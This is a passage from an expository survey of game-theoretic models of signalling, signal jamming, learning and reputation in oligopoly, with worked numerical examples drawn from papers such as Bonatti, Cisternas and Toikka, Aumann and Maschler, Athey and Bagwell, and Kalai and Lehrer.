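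Mergers reverse this and raise prices by more than an ordinary analysis predicts. Without cost savings, a merger from three firms to two raises the merged firm's average price by 38 per cent, compared with 28 per cent if firms do not signal, and its rival's by 20 per cent, compared with 10. Competition authorities often calculate how large a cost saving would keep prices from rising, assuming that costs are public and firms do not signal. For a merger from four firms to three, that calculation gives $4.87 per unit in the example, but the merged firm would need to save $5.81 to keep its average price from rising.

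Sweeting, Tao and Wang find that the number of firms has a very different effect when firms set quantities instead of prices. The table shows how much signalling changes the average price in the long run. Its last two columns use the same demand and costs.

| Number of firms | Outputs, identical products | Outputs, differentiated products | Prices, differentiated products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −17.2% | −8.6% | +7.7% |
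| 3 | −26.2% | −12.0% | +2.0% |
| 4 | −29.9% | −13.2% | +1.2% |
| 6 | −31.9% | −13.9% | not reported |

With identical products and linear demand, when a firm raises its output by one unit, its m rivals together cut theirs by m/(m + 1) units. That is half a unit with one rival and five sixths of a unit with five. As the number of rivals grows, each one reacts less but their combined reaction grows, so a firm still has good reason to look low-cost in a market with many firms.

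The percentages overstate how much the effect grows with the number of firms, because prices without signalling are lower when there are more firms. With identical products, signalling lowers the price by about 0.07 in both cases, from 0.40 with two firms and from 0.23 with six. The effect therefore does not grow steadily with the number of firms, but it also does not fade as it does in the price-setting model.

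## Rivals who see only a noisy market price

In Sweeting, Tao and Yao's model, a firm can infer its rival's cost to within a fraction of a cent from the rival's price. Many real firms see much less. A copper producer knows its own output and the market price but not each rival's output, and the price also moves with demand.

Hidden outputs make beliefs private, as secret prices did in the earlier example. Each firm interprets the market price using its own output, which its rival cannot see, so each must form beliefs about the other's beliefs. Economists call this problem "forecasting the forecasts of others."

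### Signal jamming

A firm may want to distort the price even if it has no private information. In Riordan (1985), *Imperfect Information and Dynamic Conjectural Variations*, firms compete in quantities for two rounds without seeing the demand curve or each other's outputs. Weak demand in one round tends to persist into the next. A firm that raises its first-round output lowers the price, which makes its rivals think that demand is weak, so they produce less in the second round.

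To see how large this effect can be in the duopoly, suppose everyone knows that both firms have a cost of 2, and the price is A minus total output. A is the same in both rounds, but the firms know only that it averages 10. Let δ = 1. After the first round, firm 1 estimates A by adding its own output and the output it expected from firm 2 to the price. If firm 2 secretly produced x more than expected, firm 1's estimate is too low by x, so it cuts its second-round output by x/3.

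For a small x, this raises firm 2's second-round profit by an average of 8/9 for each extra unit. Both firms have the same incentive, so each produces 2.96 in the first round instead of 2.67. The expected price falls from 4.67 to 4.07, and each firm's expected first-round profit falls from 7.11 to 6.15.

Neither firm succeeds in misleading the other. Firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 2.96, so it works out A correctly. But firm 2 still has a reason not to go back to 2.67. If it did, the price would be 0.30 higher than firm 1 would expect at the true A, so firm 1 would overestimate demand and produce 0.10 more in the second round.

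Economists call this signal jamming, which means distorting what rivals observe without having private information to convey. The term comes from Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, where an entrant doesn't know how profitable it will be and uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. An established firm preys on the entrant to make that profit harder to interpret. Entrants in Kreps and Wilson's game are unsure what kind of incumbent they face, whereas in Fudenberg and Tirole's model everyone knows the predator's characteristics and the entrant is unsure only about its own prospects.

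Bengt Holmström's model of managers' careers has the same structure. Neither a manager nor the market knows the manager's ability, and the market estimates it from past results. The manager works harder to look able, but the market expects the extra effort and allows for it. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of Holmström's mathematics without qualitatively changing the results.

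Bernhardt and Taub (2014), in *Learning about Common and Private Values in Oligopoly*, argue that two-round models exaggerate the incentive to manipulate rivals. In those models, a firm bears the cost of manipulation in the first round and gets the benefit in the second, when it no longer has any reason to manipulate. In their model, a firm bears the cost and gets the benefit at the same time.

### Private costs and a noisy price

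Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka (2017), in *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information*, combine signal jamming with private information. Each of n firms knows its own constant unit cost, which never changes. The others know only that it is an independent draw from a normal distribution with variance g. Firms choose outputs continuously until a final date T, and the price is

price = p̄ − total output + demand shock

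where p̄ is the price at which demand falls to zero, apart from the shock. Everyone sees the price, but nobody sees the shock or a rival's output.

The public belief μ is now an expected value instead of a probability. It is the average cost in the industry as estimated by an outsider who knows the firms' strategies but sees only prices. Bonatti and colleagues look for equilibria in which every firm uses the same strategy, firm i's output is linear in its cost and in past prices, and the history matters only through beliefs. They prove that every such strategy has the form

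qᵢ = αcᵢ + βμ + k

where cᵢ is firm i's cost. The numbers α, β and k change over time but are the same for all firms. In equilibrium α is negative, so a firm with a higher cost produces less.

### The Kalman filter

The Kalman filter is a rule for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy data when the relationships are linear and the random variables are normally distributed. It compares each new observation with its predicted value and moves the estimate by a fraction of the difference. The fraction is larger when the old estimate is uncertain and smaller when the data are noisy.

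In a one-round example of the duopoly, p̄ = 10, each firm's cost has mean 2 and variance g = 1, and the demand shock has mean 0 and variance s² = 1. In one-shot play, a firm with cost c produces 11/3 − c/2, so α is −1/2 and the outsider expects a price of 4.67. If the two firms' costs sum to one unit more than expected, they together produce half a unit less, and the price is half a unit higher.

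Let γ be the variance of the outsider's estimate of total cost, which starts at 2g = 2. The filter's two formulas are

new estimate of total cost = old estimate + K × (price − expected price), with K = |α|γ / (α²γ + s²)

1/γ′ = 1/γ + α²/s²

Here K is 2/3. If the price is 5.27, 0.60 more than expected, the estimate of total cost rises from 4 to 4.4, and μ rises from 2 to 2.2. The variance falls from 2 to 4/3.

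The price does not appear in the second formula, so the variance falls by the same amount whether the price is high or low. Everyone can therefore work out in advance how precise the public belief will be at any date. In continuous time, γ falls at the rate α²γ²/s², and each unit of surprise in the price moves μ by λ = |α|γ/(ns²).

### A private belief from two numbers

Firm 1 knows more than the outsider, because it can subtract its own output from the total. Whatever surprise is left must come from firm 2's cost or from the demand shock. After a price of 5.27, its estimate of firm 2's cost is:

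| Firm 1's cost | Firm 1's output | Its estimate of firm 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 2.04 |

If the price is high even though a low-cost firm 1 produced a lot, it concludes that firm 2 probably produced little and has a high cost. A high-cost firm 1 has less reason to draw this conclusion, because its own low output can explain most of the high price.

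Each estimate in the table equals 1.2 × 2.2 − 0.2 × c₁. Bonatti and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Firm i's private belief μᵢ about its rivals' average cost is a weighted average of the public belief and its own cost:

μᵢ = zμ + (1 − z)cᵢ

With two firms, z = 4g/(2g + γ), which is 1.2 when γ is 4/3. The weight on the firm's own cost is negative because the outsider learns about the average cost without learning which firm has the higher one. If one firm's cost is above the average, the outsider thinks the other's is probably below it. After seeing the price of 5.27, the outsider thinks the two costs have a correlation of −0.2, which equals 1 − z.

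At the start, γ is 2g and z is 1, so firm 1's estimate of firm 2's cost is the prior mean. As prices accumulate, γ approaches 0 and z approaches 2. Firm 1's estimate then becomes 2μ − c₁, twice the average cost minus its own, which is firm 2's exact cost. With n firms, z rises from 1 to n/(n − 1), and each firm ends up knowing its rivals' average cost.

The formula also lets each firm work out what its rival believes from its own estimate of the rival's cost. Suppose firm 2's cost is 2, so it estimates firm 1's cost as 2.24. It knows that firm 1 estimates firm 2's cost as 1.2 × 2.2 − 0.2 × c₁. Substituting 2.24 for c₁, it expects that estimate to be 2.19. The same substitution works at every higher level of beliefs about beliefs, so the public belief, the date and a firm's own cost determine its whole chain of beliefs.

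Bonatti and colleagues took this idea from a model of financial markets. In Foster and Viswanathan (1996), *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others*, several traders each have a noisy estimate of an asset's value and learn about each other's estimates from total order flow. The market maker, who sees only that flow, corresponds to the outsider. But traders with good information hold back to keep it hidden, whereas low-cost firms overproduce to reveal their low costs.

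### Departing from the strategy unseen

Suppose firm 1 secretly produces 0.30 more than its strategy prescribes. The price is 4.97 instead of 5.27, and μ rises to 2.1 instead of 2.2. Because only firm 1 knows that the public belief is now wrong, firm 2 applies the usual formula to the lower μ and underestimates firm 1's cost by an extra 0.12.

Firm 1 therefore has to track two numbers. One is μ, which it needs to predict what its rivals will do. The other is the value μ would have had if firm 1 had followed its strategy, which it needs to estimate its rivals' costs. The two are equal as long as firm 1 never deviates.

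The shocks are normally distributed, so any price is possible and a rival can never be sure that a firm has deviated. Unlike in the entry game and the duopoly with visible outputs, the modeller therefore does not have to choose off-path beliefs about rivals. Only the firm that deviated knows it did, and requiring it to behave sensibly afterwards would not change the possible outcomes, so Bonatti and colleagues can use Nash equilibrium.

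### Splitting output into a best reply and a signal

A firm's best output at any moment is

q = (p̄ − expected output of rivals − c)/2 − (λ/2) × ∂V/∂μ

where V is the firm's value function. The first term is the best reply in a one-shot game. The second comes from the effect of output on the public belief. An extra unit of output lowers the price by 1 and μ by λ, and the derivative ∂V/∂μ is the value to the firm of a small rise in μ. That value is normally negative, because rivals who think a firm has a high cost produce more. The second term therefore adds to output.

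Continuous time makes this problem easier. In any instant, output only slightly changes the direction in which the belief moves, so its effect on future profit is linear and the problem has exactly one best output. In discrete time, output moves the belief by a whole step. Since V curves upwards in the belief, the firm's objective might curve upwards too, which makes it harder to guarantee that a best output exists.

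To find an equilibrium, Bonatti and colleagues show that if the rivals use linear strategies, V is quadratic and the best reply is linear. They then require the best reply to have the same α, β and k as the rivals' strategies, which gives a set of differential equations. The variance γ is known at the start, and at the end the weights must be those of a firm that cares only about current profit, because nothing is left to gain from signalling. The equations have to be solved together because the strategies and the speed of learning determine each other.

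In equilibrium, k = −p̄(α + β), so a firm whose cost is p̄ produces nothing if the public belief is also p̄.

### Learning without signalling

Firms could respond to the evidence in prices in the three ways described for the duopoly. Firms that kept a fixed prior would always produce 11/3 − c/2, so the weight on own cost would stay at −1/2.

Short-sighted firms learn from prices but ignore the effect of their outputs on other firms' beliefs. In the two-firm case, their strategies depend on how much of the initial uncertainty about total cost remains:

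| Uncertainty left (γ/2g) | Weight z on μ in a firm's belief | Weight α on own cost in output | Weight β on μ in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.33 | −0.60 | 0.27 |
| 25% | 1.60 | −0.71 | 0.38 |
| 0% | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.67 |

The weight on a firm's own cost grows because that cost becomes evidence about its rival's cost. If μ is fixed and precise, a firm with a higher cost must have a rival with a lower one. The higher-cost firm cuts its output both because production is expensive and because it expects more competition.

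The last row gives a firm's response to its own cost with μ held constant. But by then μ is the true average, so it rises by 1/2 if the firm's cost rises by 1. The full effect on output is −1 + 0.67/2 ≈ −2/3, compared with −1/2 at the start. The −2/3 is also the response in a duopoly with p̄ = 10 where both firms know each other's costs and firm 1 produces (10 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3.

### What far-sighted firms add

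Far-sighted firms also consider their influence on μ, which changes all three parts of their strategies. They produce more regardless of their costs (signal jamming), which raises k. Rivals expect this extra output, so it does not affect what they learn.

The other changes do affect learning. A low-cost firm expands more than a high-cost firm, because extra output costs it less and it gains more when a rival cuts back. α is therefore more negative than it would be for short-sighted firms. A firm also produces more if it privately believes that its rivals have high costs, to signal that it expects to produce aggressively in the future. This motive exists only because the firm's belief is private.

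These effects weaken over time because a firm has less time left to benefit from a rival's retreat, and because beliefs become more precise and so respond less to the price. Meanwhile, learning increases the size of the weight on a firm's own cost. Bonatti and colleagues show that, in a long enough market, this weight is largest in absolute value at an intermediate date, when firms have learned a lot but still have reason to signal. With no discounting, its absolute value has a single peak.

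The difference between two firms' outputs is α(c₁ − c₂), so an efficient firm's lead over its rival also peaks in the middle. Bonatti and colleagues ran 500 simulations of a two-firm industry with costs of 1 and 4. The low-cost firm quickly took a larger share of the market than it would keep in the long run. An economist who measured concentration soon after the market opened would therefore overestimate its long-run level.

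Signalling also lowers the price. An outsider with belief μ expects a price of

p̄ − nk(1 − μ/p̄)

In the duopoly with μ = 2, the short-sighted k of 10/3 gives an expected price of 4.67, the usual one-shot price. If signalling raised k to 4, the expected price would fall to 3.60. When μ is below p̄, the expected price stays below the complete-information price for an industry with average cost μ and reaches it only at the end. Without discounting, the expected price rises steadily, and Bonatti and colleagues compare this pattern with prices in Britain's newly deregulated electricity market.

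Consumers therefore always expect to do better than under complete information. Expected profits are below the complete-information level at the start, when firms overproduce, and at the end, when they still don't know each other's costs exactly. In between, expected profits can be higher than under complete information, because firms' output responds strongly to their costs, which shifts production to the firms with lower costs.

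Bonatti and colleagues prove that this last result can hold over the whole remaining life of a market if the average cost is close to p̄, which means that a firm with an average cost can barely make a profit. Their example sets the average cost exactly equal to p̄. The formula above then gives an expected total output of zero, and each firm has a 50 per cent chance of starting with a negative output. The result therefore depends on an assumption that fails badly in their example.

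### Where play ends up

The weight on a firm's own cost never falls below 1/2 in absolute value, so prices always contain some information about costs. With g = s² = 1 and two firms, the variance γ at time t is at most 2/(1 + t/2), which is 1/3 at t = 10 and about 0.04 at t = 100. As the market's life gets longer, the public belief converges to the true average cost, and outputs converge to the complete-information equilibrium for the actual costs.

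With three or more firms, each learns the average of its rivals' costs but not each rival's cost. In a three-firm market with p̄ = 10, a firm with a cost of 2 cannot tell whether its rivals' costs are 1 and 3 or both 2. Its output is 2 in either case, because its rivals affect the price only through their total output. With curved demand or rising unit costs, the average would generally not be enough.

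### When signalling is too strong

For some parameters, no equilibrium of this kind exists, because signalling strengthens itself. If firms' outputs respond strongly to their costs, the price becomes more informative and beliefs respond more to it. Each firm then has more to gain by moving the price, so low-cost firms expand even further. If the firms are patient, start out very uncertain about costs and see a price with little noise, this process may not settle at any set of weights.

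Bonatti and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if g/s² is less than the larger of r/κ and 1/(3nT). Here r = −ln δ is the discount rate per unit of time, T is the length of the market, and κ depends on the number of firms, n. For two firms, κ is about 0.32. With two firms and g = s², the condition holds if δ is below about 0.72 or the market lasts less than a sixth of a unit of time.

The condition is stricter than necessary. With δ = 0.90 and two firms, it guarantees an equilibrium only if g/s² is below about 0.3 or the market is very short, but the paper plots one with g/s² = 2 in a market lasting 5 units. However, the paper also shows that without discounting, for any values of the other parameters, no such equilibrium exists if the market is long enough.

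Bernhardt and Taub find a similar limit in a different model, where two firms receive private information about demand and costs, see a noisy signal of the final price and then choose their outputs. When firms have little private information about their own circumstances, there is one linear equilibrium. When they have more, there are two, and both firms respond weakly to their private information in one and strongly in the other. When they have more still, there is no linear equilibrium. Here too, a strong response by one firm makes the price more informative, which encourages a strong response by the other.

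Neither result rules out equilibria in which outputs are not linear in costs and beliefs, but nobody has a practical way of finding them. An economist applying the model to patient firms in a market with fairly little price noise could easily find that it makes no prediction.

### Testing the assumptions

Bonatti and colleagues show that their linear equilibrium holds even when a firm can deviate to a nonlinear strategy, so in this respect linear strategies are less restrictive than they look. They cannot prove that there is only one linear equilibrium, although their numerical work suggests so.

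The larger drawback of linearity is that outputs and costs can be negative. If output could not fall below zero, it would no longer be linear in cost, the outsider's estimate would no longer be normally distributed, and the Kalman filter would not apply. This matters little in the duopoly example. About 2 per cent of costs are negative, but a firm starts with a negative output only if its cost is above 7.33, more than five standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation were 3 instead of 1, about 4 per cent of firms would start with a negative output, and a quarter would have negative costs.

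The symmetry assumption is harder to drop. If firms' costs came from different distributions, the outsider would have to track a separate estimate for each firm and the correlations between them. Bonatti and colleagues call the resulting equations daunting. Symmetry also explains why a firm learns only its rivals' average cost. All rivals respond to cost in the same way, so a change in any one rival's cost has the same effect on the price. In a market with one large firm and several small ones, the price might reveal more about individual firms than it does in this model.

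The assumption that costs are independent matters much less. If costs are positively correlated, z starts below 1, because a firm's high cost suggests that its rivals also have high costs. The rest of the analysis still holds. With two firms, a market that starts with negatively correlated costs is the same as one that started with independent costs and has been running for some time.

The results change when one firm's cost depends partly on what the others know, as when each firm has information about the price of a shared input. Evidence that one firm has a low cost then suggests that all of them do, so rivals expand, which weakens the incentive to look efficient. In the extreme case, where all firms have the same cost and each has only part of the information about it, they limit output at first and raise it sharply near the end.

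The fixed end date is mainly a technical convenience. If signalling is weak enough, the equilibria converge, as T grows, to an equilibrium of a market with no end date. With two firms and δ = 0.9, the proof requires the variance of costs to be less than 1 per cent of the variance of the demand shock.

### When the rival's evidence is also hidden

All the firms in this model see the same price, so the public belief gives them a common reference point. A rival might instead have its own source of information, such as customers who mention the discounts they received. The firm that gave the discounts wouldn't know what the rival had heard.

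Cisternas and Kolb (2021), in *Signaling with Private Monitoring*, study this problem with an informed sender and an uninformed receiver. The sender's type is fixed and drawn from a normal distribution. The receiver privately sees a noisy signal of the sender's actions, and the sender sees only a noisy public signal of the receiver's responses. The sender must therefore guess what the receiver believes, partly from its own past actions, because if it acted aggressively, the receiver probably saw signs of aggression.

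The receiver did not see those actions, so it has to estimate the sender's guess. Cisternas and Kolb show that the chain ends here too. In equilibrium, the sender's belief about the receiver's belief is

χ × (sender's type) + (1 − χ) × (public belief)

where χ starts at 0 and stays below 1. The receiver can estimate this by estimating the type, which it was doing already. χ grows as the sender reveals more through its actions, and a clearer public signal of the receiver's responses holds it down.

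If that public signal is uninformative, χ equals the share of its initial uncertainty that the receiver has resolved. Suppose types have a mean of 0 and the receiver has resolved 60 per cent of its uncertainty. A sender of type 2 expects the receiver's estimate to be 1.2, and a sender of type −2 expects −1.2. If everyone saw the receiver's evidence, both senders would agree on what the receiver believed.

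This disagreement gives types another reason to act differently, which Cisternas and Kolb call the history-inference effect. The effect can make actions more or less informative, depending on what the sender wants. In one example, a leader wants to adapt to new conditions while staying coordinated with a follower. Leaders facing more extreme conditions assume that the follower has already moved further in that direction, so they move further themselves. The follower learns more than it would if the leader could see its belief, but the team performs worse because the two coordinate less well while the follower is learning.

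In another example, a politician with a private bias wants to look unbiased on a certain date. A more biased politician expects to have a worse reputation and corrects for it more strongly, so the different types behave more alike and reveal less about themselves. The politician can be better off not knowing how the public sees them. This result does not carry over directly to oligopoly, because a firm that wants to look low-cost has a different aim.

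The published version, Cisternas and Kolb (2025), *Signalling with Private Monitoring*, applies the method to monetary policy. *The Central Banking Beauty Contest* (2024), a post by the same economists on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains the result. A central bank that wants to boost output is tempted to create more inflation than the public expects. If it has only imprecise data on what the public expects, a surprise today raises future expectations more slowly, so the bank creates more inflation. But if the data get poor enough, inflation can fall. The bank then relies more on its own past actions to judge what the public thinks, which makes its policy more informative, so public beliefs respond more quickly again.

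The method would need a further extension to cover a duopoly in which both firms have private costs and each privately monitors the other. In the main model, only the sender has a type, and the receiver cares only about the present. Cisternas and Kolb also prove that an equilibrium exists, but only for games up to a certain length, which is shorter when the receiver starts out more uncertain about the sender's type.

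## How much is learned in the long run, and when learning stops

In Bonatti and colleagues' noisy market, prices carry some information about costs for as long as the firms compete, so the public belief converges to the truth. In other games, a player with private information does better by not acting on it, so its rivals may stay in doubt forever. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how much such a player should reveal when its gains are its rival's losses.

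### Using information gives it away

Suppose two firms each choose to advertise in city A or city B in every round. In one of the cities, customers switch from firm 2 to firm 1 if both firms advertise there, so firm 1 gains 1 and firm 2 loses 1. Otherwise, both firms get 0. Only firm 1 knows which city it is, and it stays the same in every round. Firm 2 sees where firm 1 advertises but not its own losses, and both firms care only about their average payoff over a very long time. Let μ be the probability firm 2 assigns to that city being A.

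Firm 1 chooses the row and gets 1 at the top left if the city is A, 1 at the bottom right if the city is B, and 0 elsewhere. This is a standard example in Renault (2008), *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*. If the firms met only once, firm 1 would go to the right city and, at μ = 1/2, would meet firm 2 there half the time. If it did the same in the long game, firm 2 would learn from the first move which city to avoid, and firm 1 would earn nothing afterwards.

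Firm 1 can instead ignore what it knows and choose A with the same probability x whichever city is the right one, so firm 2 learns nothing from its choices. Firm 1's expected payoff is then μx when firm 2 chooses A and (1 − μ)(1 − x) when firm 2 chooses B. Setting x = 1 − μ makes these equal and guarantees firm 1 an expected payoff of μ(1 − μ) in every round, or 1/4 at μ = 1/2.

The function u(μ) is the value of the game in which the informed player ignores its information. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the actual game is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. Here u(μ) = μ(1 − μ) is concave, so firm 1 can do no better in the long run than ignore its information.

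If the 1s are changed to −1s, firm 1 loses customers when both firms advertise in the special city. It can avoid this by always advertising in the other one. Firm 2 will work out which city is special but can't use the information, so firm 1 earns 0. If firm 1 hid what it knew, it would earn u(μ) = −μ(1 − μ), or −1/4 at μ = 1/2. This function is convex and equals 0 at both ends, so the smallest concave function above it is 0 everywhere, and full revelation is best.

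In a third example of Renault's, the informed player should reveal part of what it knows. The uninformed player has three moves, and the informed player's payoffs are:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the uninformed player knew the state, it would choose middle in A and left in B, and the informed player would get 0. If its belief stayed at μ = 1/2, it would choose right, where both rows average 0. The informed player can do better by drawing a row at the start, top with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and playing that row forever. Seeing top raises the uninformed player's belief in A to 3/4. The top row then averages 3, 1 or 1, depending on the uninformed player's move. The bottom row works the same way with the states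 reversed. The informed player therefore averages at least 1 a round, and the uninformed player's belief stays at 3/4 or 1/4 after the first round.

The same argument works in general. The informed player can bring about any set of posteriors that averages back to the prior. If it moves the belief to one of them and then reveals nothing more, its expected payoff is the average of u over those posteriors. The best average it can reach this way is the value, at the prior, of the smallest concave function that is never below u.

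### Why the belief must settle

The informed player can do better for a while by releasing information slowly and exploiting each piece before its rival has fully adjusted, but the rival's belief can move only a limited amount in total.

An outsider who knows the strategies expects the belief to stay the same on average from each round to the next, so changes in different rounds are uncorrelated and their expected squares add up to the variance of the final belief. A belief that starts at μ and stays between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ). If the belief starts at 1/2, the expected squares add up to at most 1/4, so on average it moves by 0.1 or more in at most 25 rounds, however long the game lasts.

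Renault relates the expected movement of the belief in a round directly to how differently the types act in that round, so once the belief has almost stopped moving, the types must be acting almost alike. The informed player's payoff in a round exceeds u at the current belief by at most a multiple of the belief's expected movement in that round. In the first advertising example at μ = 1/2, the informed player's average payoff over T rounds is at most 1/4 + 1/√T, which is 0.35 for 100 rounds and 0.26 for 10,000.

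With a finite number of rounds, one can compute the value of the game backwards from the last round, using the belief as the state. But the uninformed player can calculate its belief only if it knows its rival's strategy. Elon Kohlberg found an optimal strategy for the uninformed player that doesn't require updating a belief. In the advertising example at μ = 1/2, firm 2 keeps running averages of what firm 1 would have earned so far if the city were A and if it were B. It chooses its moves so that neither average stays above 1/4.

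The result changes in several ways outside this setting:

- Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) replace the long-run average with more general payoffs that depend only on what happens in the long run. The informed player can still guarantee the concave function's value, but the uninformed player may be unable to hold it to that amount.
- Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the uninformed player with a series of players who each play once. The result survives if they see all past moves. If they see them imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes earn more.
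- If both players have private information, the game may have no long-run value. Renault gives an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which player 1 can guarantee no more than −1/4, and player 2 can hold player 1 to no less than 0.

Competing firms can usually both gain or both lose, so their games are not zero-sum. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* shows that when players are patient and only one of them has private information, every Nash equilibrium payoff is close to the payoff of some equilibrium in which the informed player reveals information only finitely many times.

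### Cartels that prefer not to know

Colluding firms may choose to learn nothing about each other's costs. In *Collusion With Persistent Cost Shocks* (Athey and Bagwell, 2008), firms set prices that everyone sees, and each firm's cost is private and independent of the others'. A cartel would like its lowest-cost member to serve the whole market, but that gives every firm a reason to claim a low cost.

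To see what firms give up to make their claims credible, suppose two firms sell the same good to buyers who want one unit in total and will pay up to 10. Each firm's cost is 1 or 3 with equal probability and never changes. If both always charge 10 and split the market, a low-cost firm earns 4.50 a round and a high-cost firm earns 3.50.

Suppose instead that high-cost firms charge 10 and low-cost firms charge a lower price p, so the firm with the lower price gets all the customers. A high-cost firm that charges 10 sells only when its rival also has a high cost, and it earns 1.75 on average. If it charged p, it would sell 3/4 of a unit on average and earn 0.75(p − 3). It would do so in every round unless p were at most 5.33. At that price, a low-cost firm earns 3.25 on average, so firms of both types do worse than under the single price. Having the lower-cost firm produce saves 0.50 a round,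 far less than the firms lose by cutting prices.

Athey and Bagwell prove that if costs are permanent and firms are patient enough, the best collusive scheme is for all firms to charge one price and share the market equally, whatever their costs. Their proof assumes that the distribution of costs is log-concave, as uniform and normal distributions are. Every type acts the same way, so beliefs stay at the prior. The firms choose this scheme because they do better as a group if none of them has a reason to prove its cost, whereas in the advertising game the informed firm is hiding its information from an opponent.

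The scheme depends on a threat to punish cheating. In the example, a low-cost firm that charged slightly less than 10 would earn almost 9 in that period. Even if cheating left it with no profit afterwards, it would keep to the agreement only if δ were at least 1/2. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico find that when firms are too impatient to sustain one rigid price, the cartel may let low-cost firms charge less so that they have less reason to cheat. As in the duopoly with known costs, firms cannot threaten to punish cheating if their strategies depend only on beliefs.

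The result is less clear-cut when costs change. If a firm's cost is persistent but not permanent, the best scheme shifts some production to lower-cost firms. With two possible cost levels, the cartel can even have the lowest-cost firm produce everything at the monopoly price if firms are patient enough relative to how long costs last. A firm with a temporarily high cost can accept a smaller share now because it can expect a larger one later. In the supplement to *Collusion with Persistent Cost Shocks*, Athey and Bagwell also let total sales fall as the price rises. Prices are then partly rigid, and fully rigid if demand responds little enough to price.

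### Reputations that wear away

An incumbent in the chain-store game can keep its rivals in doubt about its type until near the end. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) show that in games with no last round, this doubt cannot last forever if rivals see the player's actions imperfectly.

In their example, a long-lived firm meets a new customer in every round. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer either trusts it or doesn't. Their payoffs, with the firm's first, are:

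| | Customer trusts | Customer does not trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always raises the firm's payoff in the current round by 1. Customers never see effort, but everyone sees whether the result is good, which happens with probability 0.9 after high effort and 0.3 after low effort (illustrative numbers). The firm may be a committed type that always makes high effort, and μ is the probability customers assign to this.

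Suppose first that strategies depend on the past only through μ. If an ordinary firm were certain to make high effort in some round, both types would act alike and the result could not change μ. The firm's future payoffs would then be the same whatever it did, so it would make low effort and gain 1. An ordinary firm must therefore make low effort with positive probability in every round, so the results keep giving evidence about its type, and μ goes to 0.

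Cripps and colleagues prove this for every Nash equilibrium. If μ settled strictly between 0 and 1, results would no longer be informative, so the ordinary firm would have to be acting almost exactly like the committed type. Customers would trust it, and one bad result would hardly change their minds. The ordinary firm could then choose low effort occasionally at almost no cost, but these lapses would eventually reveal its type.

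Learning can be slow. If an ordinary firm makes high effort 90 per cent of the time, it gets a good result with probability 0.84, compared with 0.90 for the committed type. A good result multiplies the odds of commitment by 1.07, and a bad one multiplies them by 0.625. On average, the odds take about 270 rounds to fall from 10:1 to 1:10.

The result is therefore compatible with an earlier theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, which holds that a patient enough firm's expected average payoff at the start is close to 2 or higher in every equilibrium. Without the committed type, the firm could get at most 1.83 with these numbers. The reputation raises the firm's payoff early on, and a patient firm can keep its reputation long enough for the later loss to matter little. An economist who studies a decades-old market would see little of that benefit.

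The theorem requires that the committed type's action not be an equilibrium choice for an ordinary firm in a single round. It also requires noise, because if customers saw effort directly, one lapse would reveal an ordinary firm at once and could switch play to a bad equilibrium, so the firm could keep its reputation permanently. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004), a follow-up, covers the case where the firm cannot see what its opponents believe. Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputations should let types change, as costs do in Mester's model. For example, a new owner might take over the firm without customers noticing, so customers could no longer be sure of its type from its past.

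### Learning strategies as well as types

In all these games, players in equilibrium know each other's strategies and are unsure only of types. A firm entering a new market may not know its rivals' strategies either. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, therefore give each player a prior over its opponents' entire repeated-game strategies. Each player knows its own payoffs, chooses a best reply to its beliefs and updates them by Bayes' rule.

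Kalai and Lehrer (1993) prove that if each player's prior gives some weight, however small, to the strategies the others really use, a condition known as a grain of truth, the players' forecasts of play eventually become accurate. Play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The reason is similar to the one for the limit on belief movement. If a player initially gives the true strategy a weight of 1/1000, it gives every sequence of moves at least 1/1000 of its true probability. Its forecast errors, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and summed over all rounds, therefore come to at most ln 1000, or about 6.9, on average. Forecasting a move at 50 per cent when its true probability is 90 per cent adds 0.37 to this sum, so the player can make such a mistake in fewer than 19 rounds on average.

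The theorem is weaker than it seems. *Belief Learning*, a survey article, explains that players learn to predict only what actually happens. Two firms that never cut prices may each wrongly believe forever that the other would respond to a cut with a price war. Play also need not converge to the one-shot equilibrium, because patient players can settle into any of the many equilibria of the repeated game, including collusive ones.

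### Can a prior contain the truth?

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that reasonable priors often rule out the strategies that players end up choosing. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with a fixed but unknown probability, and starts with a uniform prior over it. If the opponent has shown heads in 6 of 10 rounds, the player who wants to match forecasts heads with probability 7/12 and plays heads for certain. Each player expects the other to randomise, but neither ever does, so each gives zero weight to the kind of strategy the other is using.

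A wider range of beliefs does not solve the problem. If each player thinks that the other's memory goes back k rounds, the best reply generally needs a longer memory. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that, for a large class of games, no set of strategies meets three conditions together:

1. Players can learn to predict any strategies in the set.
2. The set contains a best reply to each player's belief.
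3. The set is diverse, so that if it contains a strategy, it also contains certain variations on it.

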